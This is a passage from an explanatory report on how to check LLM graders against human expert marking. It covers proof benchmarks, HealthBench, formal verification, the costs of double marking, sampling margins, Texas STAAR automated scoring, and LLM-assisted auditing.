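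To check the marking, other mathematicians marked answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 comparisons between two people's judgements of the same answer. The two agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7% of cases, but on whether the logic was faulty in only 66.7%. If markers found faulty logic in 42% of answers, the rate that Schmitt and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.6, they would agree 51% of the time by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be only about 0.32. People can often check a final result against a known answer, but they have to follow the whole argument to find faulty logic.

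Kappa for the overall mark was 0.40. Schmitt and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because the second marker didn't know that a result cited by the model existed and applied to the problem, and so treated a sound step as an error. They expect this to happen much less often with the authors, who know their own fields better.

That is a good reason to prefer the author's mark to a colleague's, but not to rely on it alone. Authors can also find unfamiliar mathematics in an answer. One wrote, "I was not familiar with the correct solution from the models". For the 23 of the 77 problems described as open research questions, there may be no known solution to compare with. If the author overlooks an error, nobody else is likely to catch it.

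Each marker now both checks the model's citations and judges its reasoning. Separating these jobs would help. One person could look up every result cited in an answer and note whether it exists and is described correctly. Both markers would then receive these notes and judge only the reasoning, so any remaining disagreement would be about the argument rather than who had read more of the literature.

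### Putting the errors in on purpose

For part H of Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues started from correct human solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each of the 48 answers, they chose a target mark at random and added errors that should lower the answer to that mark under the mark scheme. The most common errors were gaps in the logic and misapplied theorems. The marking is easier to check because the researchers know where the errors are. But because they added the errors themselves, the test doesn't show how well a grader handles the mistakes that AI models make on their own.

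Ospanov and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76 between the two experts, higher than that of any model they tested. The experts may have agreed more closely than this figure suggests. Their marks had a correlation of 0.89 and a root-mean-square difference of 1.09, and the models' results imply that the reference marks had a standard deviation of about 2.3. QWK for all 48 answers together should then be about 1 − 1.09²/(2 × 2.3²) = 0.89. The published 0.76 may be an average of six QWKs, one for each problem. If so, and if the models' figures come from all 48 answers together, the models are further behind the experts than the paper suggests.

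Most answers in Part S have no human marks. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a target mark for each part of the mark scheme and wrote a solution with errors to match. It then criticised and revised the solution until it judged that the solution deserved the target mark, which became the reference mark.

When two experts checked each of 50 solutions, their marks never differed by more than one. The target marks differed from the experts' marks by two or more on about 17% of the solutions, so they are clearly less reliable than an expert's. They can still be useful for training. After the small model Qwen3.5-9B was trained on these solutions, its agreement with expert marks on the unrelated proofs in ProofBench rose from a QWK of 0.70 to 0.79.

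### Breaking a medical answer into criteria

Two good answers to a medical question may have little in common, so OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has physicians set criteria for small parts of an answer. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote criteria such as whether the answer tells the user to seek emergency care. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. An LLM grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points are added up.

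To test the grader, GPT-4.1, the researchers compared its decisions with physicians' decisions on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. They also measured how well each physician's decisions matched other physicians'. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven conversation themes.

This comparison is fair, but it covers only a small part of the marking. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation. Agreement on the 34 shared criteria doesn't show that physicians would agree on the rest, or that they would have chosen the same criteria or given them the same points. If one physician gives 10 points for recommending a scan and another thinks the scan is unnecessary, a grader can apply the criterion perfectly and still reward the wrong advice.

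### What can replace an expert's mark?

The simplest substitute for expert marking is to check only the final answer, but a right answer can come from a bad argument. Luong and colleagues describe a problem that asks for all functions with certain properties. The model tried only functions whose graphs are straight lines and gave g(x) = 5x as the only solution. This answer is correct, but the model had not ruled out any other kind of function, so the proof would earn few marks or none. On the 40 IMProofBench problems that also have short-answer questions, models' scores on those questions had a correlation of only 0.51 with experts' marks for their proofs.

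A computer can check a whole proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The computer accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Fatigue and confident wording don't affect the check. If a formal proof passes, an expert who marked the same argument as invalid should look again.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. The model's written proof also has to be translated, and the translator may repair a gap without noticing, so that the formal proof passes although the written one deserved to lose marks. A failed translation doesn't show that the written proof is wrong. In 2025, Ma and colleagues called automatic translation brittle and extremely challenging. AI models have since become much better at writing formal proofs, but a better translator may also repair more gaps.

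Formal checking doesn't give partial credit, so the program rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects nonsense. A team could use it to check each step of the mark scheme separately. For one problem in ProofBench, the scheme gives one mark for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two marks for each of three further steps. The program could confirm that a model had proved each step, but people decided what the steps were worth. A proof by another route might contain none of these steps. People also have to judge whether a proof is clear enough to follow.

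Most subjects have no such check, because no program can confirm that a history essay weighs its causes well or that medical advice suits a frightened patient. Planted errors can at least show how many errors the experts miss. A team could take sound medical answers, make one dangerous change to each, such as multiplying a dose by ten, and mix them in with the answers the physicians mark. If the physicians caught only 45 of 60 planted errors, they would probably be missing some of the models' own errors too, and the reference marks for fluent but wrong answers would be too high.

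## What does it cost to mark a large cohort, and how can the cost be cut?

Suppose a university has 1,000 essays and a marker needs 20 minutes for each. Marking every essay once takes 333 hours, and marking them all twice takes 667. Marking them all once and a random tenth a second time takes 367 hours. If the university only wants to test an LLM grader, two people could each mark a random 200 essays, which takes 133 hours in total.

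Training and adjudication add to this. The table assumes that each marker trains for six hours and then marks for up to 60 hours. It also assumes that 22% of the double-marked essays go to a senior examiner, who spends 20 minutes on each.

| Plan | Marking | Training | Adjudication | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every essay once | 333 | 36 | 0 | 369 |
| Every essay once, a tenth twice | 367 | 42 | 7 | 416 |
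| Every essay twice | 667 | 72 | 73 | 812 |
| A random 200, twice | 133 | 18 | 15 | 166 |

Measuring marker error adds only 47 hours to single marking, whereas marking everything twice adds 443. Marking only the sample of 200 costs a fifth as much as full double marking and produces reference marks of the same quality, though the other 800 students get no human mark. Writing the rubric and choosing exemplars and seeds take about as long for 200 essays as for 1,000, so they take up a larger share of a small project's budget.

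### Checking the 20 minutes

Marking times vary so much between tasks that a team should time its own markers in a trial. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2025) used software that recorded the time between opening an answer and submitting its mark. Markers sometimes left the program open during breaks, so the researchers replaced the longest 1% of times with the other markers' average for the same answer.

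In Texas, a computer program has marked most of the written answers in the state tests, known as STAAR, since December 2023. The state's education agency says that marking them all by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost $15 million to $20 million more a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). The agency puts the net saving from 2023 to 2024 at about $9.8 million (Austin Chronicle, 2026, *Making the Grade*).

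In spring 2024 the program alone decided the marks for about 7 million reading and writing answers. Even the highest estimate of the yearly saving comes to less than $3 an answer, and the true figure is lower because the yearly total covers other tests too. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, $3 pays for nine minutes of marking. Twenty minutes each would be far too long for the two-thirds of these answers that were short, but it may be reasonable for a university essay.

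### What does a sample buy?

If a grader matches the reference mark on a share p of n randomly chosen answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows the margin when p is 70%.

| Answers | Margin, in percentage points | Hours to mark each answer once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 17 |
| 200 | 6 | 67 |
| 800 | 3 | 267 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much agreement the university requires. If it requires 60%, 200 answers are enough to show that this grader passes, but they are not enough if it requires 65%. Results for small groups of students are much less certain. If 20 of the 200 answers come from students writing in a second language, the margin for that group is 20 points.

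The margin is smaller if the university only wants to know about these 1,000 essays, because it has already checked some of them. Multiplying the margin by √(1 − n/1,000), where n is the number of essays checked, reduces it from 6.4 points to 5.7 for 200 essays and from 3.2 to 1.4 for 800. This reduction doesn't apply to claims about next year's essays.

These formulas also assume that every answer gives separate information about the grader. Answers to the same question do not, because a grader that misunderstands the question will mismark many of them. Suppose a grader's agreement rate averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between questions. The table shows how well different samples predict its average rate on new questions of the same kind.

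| Sample | Margin, in points | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 answers to 4 questions | 12 | 60 |
| 800 answers to 4 questions | 10 | 76 |
| 200 answers to 40 questions | 7 | 168 |

With only four questions, 600 extra answers provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. Four questions are also too few to estimate how much the agreement rate varies between questions, so the real uncertainty is greater.

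Korthals and colleagues found large differences of this kind when they tested LLM graders on a programming course at the University of Amsterdam. Their statistical model implies that the weakest grader, gpt-4.1-nano, was right about 83% of the time on a typical question, but only 59% of the time on a question one standard deviation harder to mark. Differences between students mattered less. The same grader was right 78% of the time for a student whose answers were one standard deviation harder to mark than usual.

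### More answers, or more marks for each answer?

A team that can pay for 400 markings could have 400 answers marked once or 200 marked twice. If it wants to know how harsh or generous the grader is on average, it should usually choose more answers. Let σ² be the variance of a marker's errors and ω² the variance of the grader's own errors from answer to answer. If n answers each get k marks, then

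variance of the estimated average error = (ω² + σ²/k)/n

If the total number of markings, N = nk, is fixed, this equals (kω² + σ²)/N, which increases with k. Suppose the markers' errors have a standard deviation of 2 marks and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5.

| 400 markings | Answers | 95% margin, in marks |
|---|---|---|
| All answers marked once | 400 | 0.25 |
| 300 marked once, 50 marked twice | 350 | 0.26 |
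| All marked twice | 200 | 0.29 |
| All marked four times | 100 | 0.35 |

Marking every answer once gives the smallest margin, but then the grader's errors can't be separated from the markers'. The 50 double-marked answers in the second plan make it possible to separate them and barely widen the margin. The resulting estimate of σ² will typically be off by about a fifth, which is accurate enough to spot very inconsistent marking but not to calculate a precise PRMSE.

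The formula leaves out differences in markers' severity, which don't average out when the same people mark more answers. If markers' severities have a standard deviation of half a mark and four people share the work, severity adds a typical error of 0.25 of a mark to the average. That is twice the typical error from everything else in the first plan (0.125). In that case, adding markers would reduce the error more than adding answers, although each new marker needs training.

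Double marking can be cheaper when answers take longer to prepare than to mark. If preparing an answer takes *a* minutes and marking it takes *m*, the best number of marks per answer is about √(σ²*a*/(ω²*m*)). Suppose typing out a short handwritten answer takes five minutes and marking it takes two. With the same variances as before, the formula gives 2.1, so the team should have each answer marked twice. Second marks are also worthwhile when each reference mark has to be accurate, as it does for seeds.

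### How Texas built its human-marked set

The Texas program measures features of an answer's language and meaning, and it learns from human marks how to turn them into a score. It is not an LLM, but an exam board could still use the state's procedure for human marking to test an LLM grader.

Texas tried the program on answers from spring 2023 before adopting it. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* explains that people had marked all of these answers, and that the program marked them again after schools had received their results. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on 9,690,388 answers to 16 short questions and eight essay questions, describes the next year's procedure. The program marked every answer, and people also marked 28.2% of them without seeing the program's mark. If a person marked an answer, the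 human mark was final.

| Reason for human marking | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual wording or an unusual score | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |

The confidence figure is a statistical estimate of how likely the program's mark is to match the final human mark. The agency sent people the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence from each of two versions of the program, so they received more than a tenth of the answers in total.

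Two people marked each essay, giving 0 to 3 for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. If their marks differed by more than one point on either, an expert decided. Otherwise the two marks were added. Only a quarter of the short answers, which were worth one or two marks, had a second marker, and an expert settled any difference.

The program used at the start of the test had been trained on trial questions from earlier years. A few days after the test closed, the contractor retrained it using about 232,000 of the randomly chosen answers and re-marked everything. The contractor used 70% of those answers for training and 15% for combining two models, and held back 15% for testing.

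These test answers were probably too easy. According to the agency's report, the marks available for retraining came mainly from answers on which two people had agreed, presumably because the others were still waiting for an expert. On the two-mark questions, the program matched the human mark on about 80% of the test answers but 78.5% of the whole random sample, even though that sample included answers it had trained on. Even a team in a hurry should wait until experts have marked the disputed answers before testing.

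The random sample also has no human marks for the roughly 10% of essays that automatically received zero, mostly because they had fewer than nine words or copied the question or passage, so it can't be used to estimate how often an automatic zero is unfair.

On the short answers in the random sample, the program matched the human mark 87.1% of the time, while two people matched each other 84.8% of the time. The sample was large enough to check each question for separate groups of pupils. Among boys and among pupils still learning English, the program's agreement on one two-mark question fell below human agreement by more than the agency's limit.

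The state still sends about a quarter of answers to people, but schools now challenge far more of the results. Menchaca reports 2,758 requests to re-mark written answers on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. People did all the re-marking, and in 2026 they raised more than 13,300 scores. Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that 11 districts and schools gained a better state rating after the 2026 re-marking.

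People had given 42% of the scores that were later raised, which is more than their share of the marking, although they also receive many of the hardest answers. The raised scores therefore don't show that the program is harsher than people. Schools choose which answers to challenge, so although one in five challenged scores went up, the same rate can't be assumed for the scores that nobody challenged.

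### The bias from re-marking only the doubtful answers

Having people check doubtful answers is a sensible way to correct marks, but those answers are a poor sample for judging the grader, as the Texas figures for short questions show.

| Sample | Program and human mark agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low confidence | 72.5% | 78.9% |

Pooling the two samples would give an agreement rate of about 78% for the program, nine points too low. The low-confidence answers can also be misleading about how severely the program marks. On one two-mark question for tenth-grade pupils, the program's marks averaged 0.24 below the human marks on the low-confidence answers, but only 0.03 below on the random sample. Adding 0.24 to every mark to correct for this would have made the program's marks far too high.

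The opposite mistake is to assume that all the other marks are right. Suppose a grader flags 200 of 1,000 essays as doubtful. It is right on half of those and on 85% of the other 800, or 78% overall. If people re-mark only the flagged essays, the university might conclude that the grader is right 50% of the time, or 90% if it counts the other 800 marks as right because nobody found mistakes in them. Even if the re-marking is perfect, 120 of those 800 marks are still wrong.

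The remedy is to re-mark some of the confident answers too. If people check a random 100 of the 800 and find 85 right, the weighted estimate of accuracy is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 85% = 78%, with a margin of about 5 points. A random sample of 300 from all 1,000 essays would cost the same and have a margin of about 4 points, but it would correct fewer wrong marks.

Korthals and colleagues tested selective re-marking on 46 students' answers to 130 questions. Each LLM marked every answer 20 times, and the most common mark became its result. If fewer than 70% of the runs gave that mark, the answer went to a person. In simulations, this improved accuracy and cut human marking time by 40% to 90%. With three models combined, 70% to 90% of students' grades fell within the range that human markers had given.

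The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Four of the researchers had marked the answers, and their most common mark served as the reference. When the simulation sent an answer to a person, it used a randomly chosen mark from the same four researchers, and that mark had often helped decide the reference. A fairer test would use a marker from outside the group.

Repeated runs also can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. On the first assignment, all the models still marked slightly too low after the re-marking, because some of their harsh marks were consistent and nobody checked them. The researchers chose their cut-offs using a measure that weights unnoticed mistakes and unnecessary checks equally. An exam board would probably care more about the mistakes, so it should send more answers to people.

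### Can a second model do some of the checking?

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of estimating how often a model is right. In direct auditing, people check a sample of its answers. In LLM-assisted auditing, a second model checks many answers, and people check just enough of them to measure how often the second model is wrong. The experiments used multiple-choice questions with known answers, but the mathematics also applies to estimating how often a grader's marks are right.

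Direct auditing can use the first model's stated confidence even if the model is overconfident. The researchers group its answers by confidence, have people check a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. For GPT-5.5 on 8,000 questions, 200 checks divided in proportion to group size gave an accuracy estimate that was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. An ordinary random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8, so the grouping saves roughly a fifth of the human work. Checking the same number of answers from every group raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because too many of the checks went to small groups.

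LLM-assisted auditing needs a correction for the second model's mistakes. Let s be the share of right marks that it accepts, f the share of wrong marks that it accepts, and q the share of all marks that it accepts. The share of marks that are right is then

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose the second model accepts 75% of a grader's marks, and human checks show that it accepts 90% of right marks and 40% of wrong ones. The grader is then right on (0.75 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 70% of answers.

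The correction magnifies any error in s and f, and more machine checks can't remove that error. Even with unlimited free machine checks, direct auditing needs this many times the human checks of the LLM-assisted method for the same precision:

p(1 − p)(s − f)² / [p√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − p)√(f(1 − f))]²

In the example, this is 0.41, so using the second model takes 2.4 times as much human work as not using it, even though its judgements are right 81% of the time. If the model accepted 95% of right marks and only 10% of wrong ones, the figure would be 2.6, and using the model would save about 60% of the human work.

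Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another on two benchmarks, giving 56 pairs on each. Using the second model reduced human work in six pairs on one benchmark and in none on the other. The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 checked Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Without GPT-5.5's judgements, people would have had to check 1.45 times as many answers. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5, its judgements were right 84% of the time, but using them would have required people to check four times as many answers. Real savings would be smaller than the calculated ones, because the formula assumes that the team can find, without extra work, the ideal mix of right and wrong marks for people to check.

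Prediction-powered inference is a more promising method for estimating an average mark. The LLM grader marks all 20,000 essays, and people mark a random 200 of them. The estimate is the grader's average for all the essays plus the average difference (human mark minus grader's mark) on the 200. If the standard deviation is 3 for human marks and 2.1 for the differences, this estimate is about as precise as one from 400 human marks alone. If the differences vary more than the human marks do, this simple version is less precise than using the 200 human marks alone. Newer versions give a poor grader less weight, but Choi and colleagues note that estimating the weight from few human marks adds uncertainty.

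Errors in the human marks affect all these methods. If the 200 essays went to markers who were half a mark too harsh, the estimated average for all 20,000 would be half a mark too low. Errors in right-or-wrong checks can make a weak grader look better than it is and a good one look worse. Suppose people accept 95% of a grader's right marks and 20% of its wrong ones. A grader that is right 70% of the time will seem to be right 72.5% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time will seem to be right only 91%. Checking more answers doesn't remove this bias.

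If the team knows the human error rates, it can use the same correction as for the second model: (0.725 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.70. The correction widens the margin of error by a third, and by more if the team has to estimate the error rates from a small set of adjudicated answers. With one human check per answer and no adjudication, the team can't estimate the error rates without further assumptions.

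Human errors also distort the measured accuracy of the second model, because s and f then measure its agreement with people, not its accuracy. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for this if people and the second model make mistakes independently. If both tend to accept the same fluent but wrong answers, the correction fails and the grader still looks better than it is.
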